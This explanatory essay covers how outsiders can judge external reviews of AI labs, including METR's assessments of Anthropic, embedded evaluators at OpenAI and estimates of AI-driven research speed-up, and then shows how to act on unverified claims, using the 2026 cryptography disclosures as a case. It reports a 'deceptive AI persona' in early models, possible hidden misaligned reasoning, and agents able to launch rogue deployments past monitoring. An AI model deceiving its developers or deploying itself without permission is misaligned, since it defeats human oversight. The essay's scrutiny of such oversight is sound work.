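Next, METR sent Anthropic an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions that METR expected its judgment to depend on and wanted the company to confirm. METR published the checklist but could not publish the answers. Even so, asking direct questions makes it harder for a company to mislead by omission, because once a reviewer asks about an awkward fact, the company has to disclose it, refuse to answer or lie.

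METR then asked follow-up questions in writing and in calls with key employees. It asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors, and about a "deceptive AI persona" that had appeared in early versions of the model. It also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents it relied on.

Anthropic showed METR the version it planned to publish, and METR compared it with the unredacted report. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed and of what kind, whether the stated reasons were good, whether the result balanced the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether anything removed affected METR's own disagreements with the report. It found that the redactions were small and mostly covered technical details of training. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred, so readers could be confident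 that the rest of the text was complete.

METR graded its objections as minor, significant or critical, and a critical one would have undermined the report's main conclusion. An earlier version of its review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version listed 9 minor, 3 significant and no critical issues. Some of those 12 were new, so more than half of the original 23 were gone, many because Anthropic had revised its report. The revisions improved the report, and readers know how much it had needed fixing because METR disclosed the earlier count.

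Any careful reader could have made some of METR's objections without secret information. For example, Anthropic had treated the model's vulnerability to jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, as a sign that it could not carry out complex plans. METR thought the two were almost unrelated. Private evidence mattered most for Opus 4.1. METR agreed that the low-risk conclusion applied to this model partly because of redacted information about how it differed from Opus 4.

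METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 could in theory be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests would not reveal, though METR considered this unlikely. METR also acknowledged that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review, since the checklist answers and the interviewees both came from Anthropic. A review like this is therefore good at catching honest mistakes but much worse at catching deliberate deception.

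### What METR conceded to get access

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR investigated whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment, a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and to private information about how it used and monitored them. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them highly robust.

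The companies had no right to approve the public report, but any of them could leave silently before it approved the use of its private information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left, or whether all four would have stayed if METR had found something worse. Being able to leave gives a company some leverage over the reviewer during the work, because its departure would damage an industry-wide report and METR could not explain the absence.

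METR also flagged fewer redactions than in 2025. It mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledged that companies had removed some interesting supporting details without notice in the text.

METR acknowledged that its dependence on good relationships with the companies had affected both the silent exit option and how readily it objected to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, although an official deciding whose assurances to believe would want them.

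A reader replied under METR's post that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." The complaint is fair, but METR needs access more than it needs money. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it does not have to please a lab to pay its staff. Criticizing a lab has not obviously reduced its access either. In May, METR reported that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support the report's conclusion, and by August METR staff were at Anthropic studying far more sensitive data. This is only one case, and it doesn't show that METR would have kept its access after harsher criticism.

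### Reviewers inside the labs

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting reviewers work on their premises. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) had argued for this in September.

Tests run shortly before release come too late to prevent harm a model can do inside the company before then, as METR argued in 2025. Risk also depends on a company's monitoring and procedures, which a reviewer can't examine by only testing the model. Apollo benefits if labs accept this argument, but readers can judge it without private evidence.

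Anthropic announced on October 15 that it was giving six METR employees what it calls employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the company supplied equipment and workspace and kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. It says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

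OpenAI followed a month later with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a smaller project, in which its staff get six weeks from early December to study OpenAI's alignment tests. They will have access to a handful of models and to transcripts from earlier training and test runs, but Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-like access.

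| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like | Agreed separately with each assessor |
| Veto | None over METR's reports | Assessors publish independently, but Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Certain sensitive findings | Confidential or other non-public information |
| Pay | None for METR's November assessment, apart from free use of models | None for Transluce, though OpenAI covers computing costs |

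OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication, and it must approve the Transluce employees who take part.

Transluce's restriction on internal-only models matters most for unpublished findings. Its staff will study at least one such model, but the public will learn only about models that OpenAI has already released, not the internal ones that outsiders know least about. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and may well help the board oversee the company.

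In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that it can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This should keep rumours out of the report and make the company answerable for what its staff say. But it also lets OpenAI decline to attest to what an employee says if that employee disagrees with management. Apollo may report that OpenAI declined, and OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

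OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of that. Mowshowitz agreed, but was glad that OpenAI had brought in credible reviewers without being forced to. He was less sure about Goodfire, whose work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers and looked to him much like contract work. He also relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Goodfire's findings could be excellent, but helping a lab improve its models is a different job from judging the lab's claims.

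### One claim from August to November

The dispute over Anthropic's research speed shows what a review can add. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported the company's public estimate in August, and the account changed several times over the next three months.

| Date | Document | Position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | Faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
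| August | The private version | Probably just under two, but plausibly above it overall |
| Early November | Anthropic's share prospectus | The company "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration |
| November 5 | METR's review of the August report | One leading indicator implied 1.97 |
| November 5 | METR's own assessment | Models were improving about twice as fast as before |
| November 10 | Anthropic's amended prospectus | The company had met the threshold |

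The August report was about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, while METR's assessment was about how fast the resulting models improve. Still, the 1.97 that METR calculated is only 1.5% below two, far too small a difference for such an uncertain measurement to detect. Brinsa reports that the private version mentioned the uncertainty. Readers of the public version learned about it only from METR, about twelve weeks later.

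### How METR arrived at "about twice"

METR's November assessment was much larger than its earlier reviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees worked on it at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29. METR held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI.

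METR's public estimate relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly the score rose before and after October 2025 and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval makes the estimate look more certain than it is because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. A ratio of 1.1 would hardly be an acceleration. METR's overall judgment also drew on evidence it could not publish. Most of the team settled on about two but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

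Adding other developers' models to the calculation lowered the ratio to 1.4. Bot Mutiny relays two explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, so that the comparison understates its progress. Only the first explanation would weaken the finding, and the published data don't show which is right.

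Much of this detail disappeared as the finding spread. An Associated Press story, carried in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), opened by reporting that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's estimate covered well-specified tasks, and METR was uncertain how far the result applied to open-ended work. The estimate's baseline ran from March 2024 to October 2025.

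### Whether METR used the unreleased models

Accounts of METR's access differ. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, writes that METR lacked "unrestricted" access to Anthropic's unreleased models, which could mean it had restricted access. Brinsa reports that METR neither requested nor received permission to try them. METR's own description of its access, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports Brinsa. It lists benchmark scores for internal models, training metrics, forecasts and interviews, but not use of the models themselves. The confusion is understandable because METR did test the companies' internal models for its spring report.

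Much of the argument for a lasting acceleration depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. The internal models make a lasting acceleration look more likely, and including the most recent ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. METR could check Anthropic's analysis of the scores, but it could not rerun the tests without access to the models.

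There is no particular reason to think the scores were wrong. Anthropic's published scores have mostly held up, and scores that falsely showed acceleration would have pushed the company towards its own safety threshold. But the company was preparing to sell shares, and investors might welcome faster progress. METR could remove most of the doubt by choosing a few benchmarks at random and running them on the unreleased models itself.

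### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR roughly guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Brinsa reports that one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and that staff did not agree on AI's share.

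If the total acceleration was 1.9x, the pace rose by 0.9 times the old pace, and on this reading AI accounts for 80% of that rise, or 0.72. AI alone would then have produced a pace of about 1.7x. This arithmetic is crude because AI and other causes probably multiply each other's effects, but it shows that "about twice as fast, mostly because of AI" doesn't mean that AI alone doubled the pace.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that AI's share is lower still, at under 50%. If AI makes researchers faster, they can test more ideas, so a company has good reason to buy them more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, which has an exponent of 0.55 on labour. If labour and experiment compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for only 55% of the resulting speed-up on a logarithmic scale. Taking 55% of METR's 80%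 gives 44%.

This objection is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because experiments and final training runs are different uses of computing power. But it assumes that Anthropic scaled up its experiments in line with the gains from AI. Also, if a company bought computing power because AI had made its researchers faster, that computing power is partly an effect of AI. A forecaster may want to count it as one, while a regulator considering limits on computing power would want to separate the contribution of AI from that of computing power. Anthropic could help both by publishing how much its experiment compute had grown.

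Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons in the other direction, from an assumed doubling of overall progress due to AI to how much faster researchers must be. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. She first estimates that better algorithms must be arriving two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experiment compute matter about equally, researchers must be faster by the square of that number, or roughly four to nine times. Improvements also become harder to find as the easy ones run out, so she guesses the present figure is about ten times.

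In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. This is close to Cotra's estimate, but that estimate is very uncertain, and the staff voted with emoji reactions on Slack. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

The polls are more useful for checking the estimate Anthropic implied in April, that doubling its progress would take an uplift of about 40x. If the 12x is at all comparable with the earlier survey, progress roughly doubled with less than a third of that uplift. In that case, either causes other than AI contributed much more to the progress than METR believes, or Anthropic's estimate was far too high.

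### What the redactions leave readers to trust

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR reports that much of what the company removed had several plausible interpretations. Bot Mutiny lists the main categories of redacted information as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

The redactions affect some conclusions more than others. Readers can at least examine the published reasoning behind the 1.9x figure, but the 80% share depends much more on hidden evidence and on METR's judgment. Lorica considers it significant that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Cotra's most alarming extrapolation, that compounding acceleration could lead to superintelligence within a year, depends on there being no such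 bottleneck. An outsider could therefore be fairly confident that Anthropic has sped up, less confident about why, and considerably less confident about whether the acceleration will continue.

The result seems to have surprised METR, which counts in its favour. Mowshowitz writes that its team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt, whose formula Tadepalli used, had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. Outsiders have more reason to believe that private evidence is strong when it changed the minds of the people who saw it than when it matched what they expected.

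METR also disclosed two problems with the process, which Bot Mutiny summarises. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving models and making them safe, so METR reached no conclusion about that. One member of the team had also discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. The job offer is probably the smaller problem, because METR could correct for it but could not study data that Anthropic had decided not to provide.

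### Anthropic's reply and its threshold

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. In a post quoted by Brinsa, he confirmed that AI was speeding up the company's research but thought it was hard to determine exactly how much. He defended the redactions on the company's usual grounds of trade secrecy and not helping rivals, but conceded that they limited how much of METR's work outsiders could check.

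Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July, the company meets it if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating that research. Cotra read METR's assessment and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

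Cotra is probably right under her reading of the policy, because the second condition requires only plausible attribution, and AI does not have to account for the whole doubling. The baseline is less clear, because METR compared the recent pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, which it warned may have been an unusually slow period for Anthropic. If the company had sustained a faster pace earlier, the ratio relevant to the policy would be lower than 1.9.

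On November 10, in an amended filing for its share sale, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and that it had not relied on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows either basis, so this was a legitimate way to reach the decision. It also meant that Anthropic did not have to say whether METR was right about the current models, or whether the August report had been too reassuring.

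The statement is good evidence that Anthropic expects fast progress, since a company must be careful about what it tells investors in a prospectus. It adds little to METR's evidence about the pace in October, because Anthropic explicitly based the decision on something else. Outsiders also can't evaluate the expectation, because the details of METR's work on forecasts were redacted.

### Access without evidence

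The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, has objected that "access is not evidence". A lab can invite reviewers into its offices, give them laptops and still leave the public with nothing to check. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, made a related point, reported by EconoTimes: the expertise of the evaluators and tests that others can repeat matter alongside access. (Anthropic has been in early discussions with Hugging Face about evaluating its models.)

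The objection is right about announcements of access, which show only that a lab is willing to be seen with a reviewer, but it is too strong as a criticism of finished reviews. METR's statement that it saw the private August report and calculated 1.97 is evidence, even though readers must take METR's word for it. Inventing the number would have been risky, since Anthropic had the same report and could have contradicted it.

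In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four "AI assurance levels" to describe how much confidence an audit can justify. An audit at the lowest level lasts a limited time and relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest level, verification is continuous and should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. METR's November assessment was far below the highest level, because Anthropic supplied the figures and could decline requests.

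Raising every review to the highest level would be expensive and would expose a lab's secrets to many more people. It would make sense if a lab had strong reasons to cheat, such as a government limit on how fast it could train new models. The present dispute is mostly about what Anthropic's data mean, and stronger protection against forged data would not resolve that. A second team with the same access would help more, especially if it reached its conclusions before reading METR's.

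Voluntary access remains the harder problem, since a lab that dislikes its reviewers can stop inviting them. Mowshowitz endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thought Congress should want to see METR's full report. A subpoena would give the company less control over which documents it handed over. But legislators would need experts to interpret the documents, and labs might tell future reviewers less if they expected private reports to end up in a hearing. Competition between labs also puts pressure on them, but less. Altman promised embedded reviewers in response to a similar pledge by Anthropic, though the terms that followed were narrower than the promise.

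### Checklist for reading a review

1. Find the exact claim that the reviewer assessed. Agreement that a risk is low doesn't imply agreement with the lab's argument.
2. Separate what the reviewer tested from what it read or heard. A score that it reproduced deserves more confidence than one in a company spreadsheet.
3. Look for requests that the lab refused. Transluce has promised to report what it asked for and what OpenAI declined, and a review without such a list may be hiding large gaps.
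4. Check who could edit, delay or stop the report. If the lab could stop it, consider how many unfavourable reviews might never have appeared.
5. Match each redaction to the conclusion it affects, and lower your confidence in that conclusion only. A review can be convincing about one claim and nearly uncheckable on the next.
6. Look up who paid for the work, whether any reviewer holds shares or has sought a job at the lab, and whether the reviewer needs to be invited back.
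7. Give criticism more weight than praise if the reviewer depends on the lab's goodwill. Allow for the opposite bias if the reviewer is known for raising alarms.
8. Note the date of the evidence as well as the date of publication. By the time a review appears, the lab may be using a newer model.
9. Check whether anyone has verified the fixes. After METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its live systems, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not confirmed this.

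## Acting before a claim can be checked

People often have to act on a lab's claim before any reviewer has reported on it. Sometimes they have to act even though they think the claim is probably false, just as people buy fire insurance without expecting their house to burn down. They can decide what to do about a claim while still unsure how likely it is to be true.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

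Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss *L* if the claim is true. Acting costs *C* either way. Doing nothing costs *L* with probability *p*. The precaution therefore pays when *p* × *L* is larger than *C*, which means:

*p* > *C* / *L*

If a precaution costs 1 and the loss it would prevent is 20, the threshold for acting is 5%. Someone who gives a lab's warning a 10% chance of being true should take the precaution, and can consistently say that the warning is probably wrong.

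The formula assumes that the precaution works completely. If it would prevent only half the loss, the threshold doubles from 5% to 10%. Rushing can also cause harm. If the precaution works completely but rushing it brings a 5% chance of an accident that costs 10, the expected cost of acting rises from 1 to 1.5, and the threshold rises from 5% to 7.5%.

The rule is easy to abuse by inflating the loss. Anyone who sets *L* at a million gets a threshold of one in a million and has to act on almost every rumour. With losses that large, it is better to compare the precaution with others that the same money could buy.

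Waiting can beat acting, even above the threshold, when the precaution is irreversible and evidence is on its way. Suppose everyone will learn in a month whether the claim is true, and the precaution's cost of 1 is not refundable. If the claim is true, there is a chance *q* that the loss of 20 happens within the month. Someone who waits pays 20 in that case. If the claim proves true and the loss has not yet happened, they pay 1 for the precaution then. Acting at once is better only when:

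*p* > 1 / (1 + 19*q*)

| Chance that a true claim causes the loss within the month (*q*) | Act at once if the claim is likelier than |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 1% | 84% |

If *p* and *q* are both 10%, acting at once results in a loss of 1, and waiting results in a loss of 0.29 on average. A temporary precaution may be better than either. If a month of protection results in a loss of 0.1, using it and deciding afterwards brings the total loss to 0.2 on average. So it is worth looking for a less burdensome version of the action that can be stopped later.

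### The lattice papers that anyone could check

Two sets of AI findings about cryptography became known within two days of each other in late 2026. Outsiders could check one but not the other, and many people confused the two.

Most encryption on the internet has relied on RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large enough quantum computer could break. No such computer exists yet, but governments and companies are moving to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand one. Two of the new US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

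On November 30 Anthropic published four papers about lattices, with machine-checked proofs. Otto (2026) reported in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the results came from unreleased Claude models. The main result is a quantum attack on certain lattice problems. Anthropic had shown the results two weeks earlier to several members of a panel of outside cryptographers, who released their assessment the same day as the papers.

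The Cryptography Incident Review Group concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the new attack needs vastly more computation against the standards than the best earlier attacks do. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions. The attack matters because it improves relative to older attacks as one dimension of the problem grows, but the standards fix that dimension at 256 and get their extra security in another way.

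The proofs show that the attack works as described, but not whether someone will find a better one, which the panel thought reasonable to expect soon. The panel's advice made sense either way. It recommended continuing the move to post-quantum methods, because a much smaller quantum computer would break the old ones. It also advised combining methods based on different mathematics and designing systems so that a failed method can be replaced quickly. The US standards agency, NIST, said on December 3 that it had assessed Anthropic's research and remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

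The panel also urged labs to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. Without that information, a result like this is hard to find reassuring. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, took some comfort from the papers because they suggest that labs have been attacking the new standards and that these results are the best they found. That conclusion holds only if the labs publish their best attacks, and two days later it became clear that they had not published everything they knew about cryptography.

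### The discoveries that nobody published

On December 2 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office said in a joint statement, posted by the NSA, that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They judged that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography, but called for a faster upgrade.

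The same day, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. Its press release, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, described "a significant threat". This message is compatible with the one from the rest of the government, although Kobie (2026), in *Confused by warnings?*, took it as disagreement. The rest of the government was describing what attackers can do widely now, while the NSA was addressing people who must protect secrets for decades from adversaries who are already storing encrypted traffic in the hope of reading it later.

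Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that on December 3 the Financial Times reported the two labs' role in discovering the flaws. The labs confirmed it two days later in a joint statement on Anthropic's website (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at each lab had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had told the government promptly and restricted access to the findings, and that they would not publish their methods or exact discovery timelines. Without the timelines, outsiders cannot check how quickly the companies told the government.

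Confirmation from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre may not be independent. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, calling the discovery new and "valid". But the agency had heard about it from its American partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse did not say whether British mathematicians had checked it. Two rival labs found weaknesses separately, which is better evidence, though they have not said that they found the same ones.

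Some companies also knew of the discoveries. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare: "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that those who know the details are sworn to secrecy and would risk losing access to further information if they spoke. Johnson (2026) writes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that, as of December 6, neither the labs nor the government had named the affected standards or explained whether the discoveries break them or only weaken the assumptions behind them.

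If the labs could break a standard method in practice, they could prove it without revealing how. An outsider would generate a pair of keys and publish one, and the lab would reply with the other. But this would show attackers which method is vulnerable. The labs also couldn't give this proof if the discovery reduces the computation an attack needs but still leaves the attack impractical, which would fit their assurance that there is no immediate threat.

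### What cryptographers made of the warning

With so little information, experts studied the wording of the NSA's guidance. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, noticed that the NSA told operators to look for 256-bit elliptic curves but still allowed a larger curve and RSA in some roles. Valsorda inferred that the smaller curves, including P-256, which much of the internet uses, were likely broken or much weaker than people had thought.

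Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, read the same list with less confidence. The NSA's earlier guidance had already specified the larger curve and long RSA keys, so the list would probably include them even without a new attack and is weak evidence of one. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, add that the guidance does not say any of the listed methods has been broken or weakened.

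The security writer Bruce Schneier then reported hearing from a reliable source that P-256 was broken, but warned that cryptographers use the word differently from most people. Breaking P-256 should take about 2^128 steps, so cryptographers would count a 2^110-step attack as a break even though it would be too slow to be useful to a thief. By December 4, *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) was describing a consensus that P-256 was weaker than believed, but acknowledged that this consensus rested on hints and secondhand reports. *NSA urges post-quantum cryptography ASAP* (orthonormal, 2026) went furthest, calling the advisory fairly strong evidence of a theoretical breakthrough against the mathematics behind RSA, elliptic curves or both.

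Hurst also argued that nobody had to settle the dispute to know what to do. If one expert puts the chance of a serious weakness at 80% and another at 30%, but the threshold for hurrying is 5%, both should hurry. The threshold is probably low for many organisations because they were going to switch anyway. A June executive order already requires US agencies to move their most important systems by 2030 for key exchange and by 2031 for digital signatures. If the whole migration costs 10 but doing it early adds only 1, only that 1 should be weighed against a loss of 20, so the threshold is 5% instead of 50%.

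Waiting for evidence is also a poor option for anyone with secrets that must last. An adversary can record messages today and may eventually read them, so each month of delay puts another month of messages at risk. The case for acting early is weaker for digital signatures, since a forger needs a working attack while people still accept the old kind, though Valsorda thought signatures had become urgent too. A shop whose messages are worthless after a week has little reason to rush either change.

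The experts' disagreement does matter for stopgaps. An organisation that can't adopt post-quantum methods this year could move from P-256 to the larger curve. That would be sensible if Valsorda is right, but mostly wasted effort if the NSA was only repeating old advice. Prince advised assuming that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. If that assumption is correct, the larger curve might not help at all.

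Christopher Soghoian worried most about panic, because a rushed migration can take down important systems and would lack the years of planning and testing that went into fixing the year-2000 date bug. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, also thought people were reading too much into the advisories, and called the matter a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that other experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to move quickly.

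Outsiders can also look at what the people with the evidence did. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own migrations up from several years away to the first half of 2027, which is expensive and suggests they are sincere. Britain kept its 2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems, though Whitehouse insisted it was not optional. Labs have unusually valuable secrets to protect and can change their systems faster than a country can, so the two choices don't necessarily reflect different views of the danger. A company with ordinary secrets should probably give more weight to the British timetable, and individuals mostly need to install updates.

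### Amodei's call to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slowing the development of frontier AI. The Associated Press reported that month that Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competing labs could discuss safety.

Outsiders can judge the request for a waiver without private evidence, because the law and the competition between labs are both public. Judging whether development needs to slow depends much more on what labs see internally, including how far AI is speeding up its own development and how well they can control the models they build. In September, the best public figure for the speed-up was Anthropic's own "less than twofold". Pachocki's argument that month for slowing down relied partly on OpenAI's unpublished evaluations of its monitoring.

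Critics mostly did not address the internal evidence. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that safety work does not need to wait for a waiver. Chatbot subscribers sued four AI companies, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. In November, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. These objections concern law and sincerity, so Amodei could be right about the danger even if all of them are fair.

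The decision rule supports early action less clearly here than it did for encryption. Nobody was already planning to slow down, so all the losses from a delay count against it, including the benefits people would have had sooner. Slowing down also may not prevent the harm if other developers carry on. But a slowdown could take several forms. Talks between labs and a requirement to measure research automation would take little sacrifice and could stop at any time, unlike a long halt to training. Someone who gives the warning a 10% chance of being right could reasonably support the first two and oppose the halt.

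Waiting did bring some evidence, METR's November estimate, but only because Anthropic had let METR's staff in. An official who decides to wait should first make sure somebody is gathering the evidence.

### What to write down

Anyone who acts on an unchecked claim should keep a short record of why. A hospital's head of technology might have written this one on December 6:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
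| Claim | Unreleased models found weaknesses in cryptography now in use |
| Relying on | Anthropic, OpenAI and the NSA; the British agency heard it from the NSA |
| Status | Unchecked by anyone free to publish the details |
| Action | Protect patient records in transit with ML-KEM by June; start planning for signatures |
| Revisit | March 1, or when NIST publishes its new timetable |
| Would reverse the action | A practical attack on ML-KEM |
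| Would remove the hurry | A published account showing that the hospital's methods are unaffected |

Naming the experts one relies on is more useful than writing "experts believe", because readers can then see when several of them got the claim from the same source. Anyone who copies the claim into a budget or a briefing should keep the word "unchecked" with it, since the next reader will otherwise take it as established. A temporary measure needs a date, because without one it tends to become permanent.

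### Advice for four kinds of reader

A researcher who hears that a lab has already solved the problem they plan to work on should ask what their project would be worth if that were true. Suppose it is worth 10 if the lab hasn't solved the problem and 1 if it has, while another project is worth 6 either way. The original project remains the better choice until the chance that the lab has solved the problem passes 44%, so a rumour that raises the researcher's estimate from 20% to 40% shouldn't change the plan. The figure of 1 may be too low, because a published solution is valuable even if a lab found it first and kept it secret. Before committing to a three-year project, the researcher can spend a few weeks running a pilot and asking people who might know.

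Funders can divide a grant, paying for six months now and the rest after an agreed date, when the claim may be easier to judge. They can also fund work that is useful whether or not the claim is true. The cryptography panel wanted standards bodies to prioritise more methods based on diverse designs, which would be useful even if the unpublished discoveries were minor. A funder with many grants can risk a few on work that is useful only if an unlikely claim is true, which an individual researcher usually can't do.

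An official may be able to see the evidence, or at least ask for it, and should tell the public as much as possible about how the government reached its view. In December, officials could have said whether government mathematicians had verified the discoveries or the government had taken the companies' word for them, without obviously helping an attacker. But as Soghoian points out, NIST named no algorithms in its statement, did not appear to address the private disclosures, and did not link to the statement from its home page. Officials should also tell each group what to do and by when, so that banks and military network operators don't have to work out which warning applies to them.

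Journalists face pressure to publish before anyone knows much. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to*, argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting, and that weakening a mathematical assumption doesn't necessarily break the systems built on it. But silence also does harm. Johnson describes speculation that banks and much of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable, which spread because no details contradicted it. A reporter can write about what remains unknown, distinguish the published lattice papers from the unpublished discoveries, and return to the subject on a set date. Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, complained of "breathless" newspaper stories after Prince had already softened his first warning and simply advised following the NSA's guidelines.

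### False alarms and ignored warnings

Someone who acts at a 5% threshold should expect most of the warnings they act on to be false. Of twenty claims that each have a 10% chance of being true, about eighteen will be false. If each precaution costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 20 when the claim is true, the twenty precautions cost 20 in total and prevent an expected loss of 40. The policy is therefore worthwhile, even though acting on a warning will usually look foolish afterwards.

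A false public alarm can also make people less likely to heed later warnings. If it leads a tenth of the audience to ignore the next genuine warning, and the loss is again 20, the audience loses nearly 2 on average when that warning comes, which is more than the loss from taking the original precaution. It can therefore make sense to take a precaution privately when the probability is too low to justify alarming everyone else. Warnings also reduce trust more slowly when they include an honest probability, because a forecaster who gave a 10% chance isn't proved wrong when nothing happens.

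In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. It released the model nine months later, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. The precaution was temporary and had fairly minor downsides, so it may well have been reasonable, but people still cite it as an example of hype. Anthropic's lattice announcement also drew a backlash from security specialists, even though the company had written that the results had no practical consequences for today's systems.

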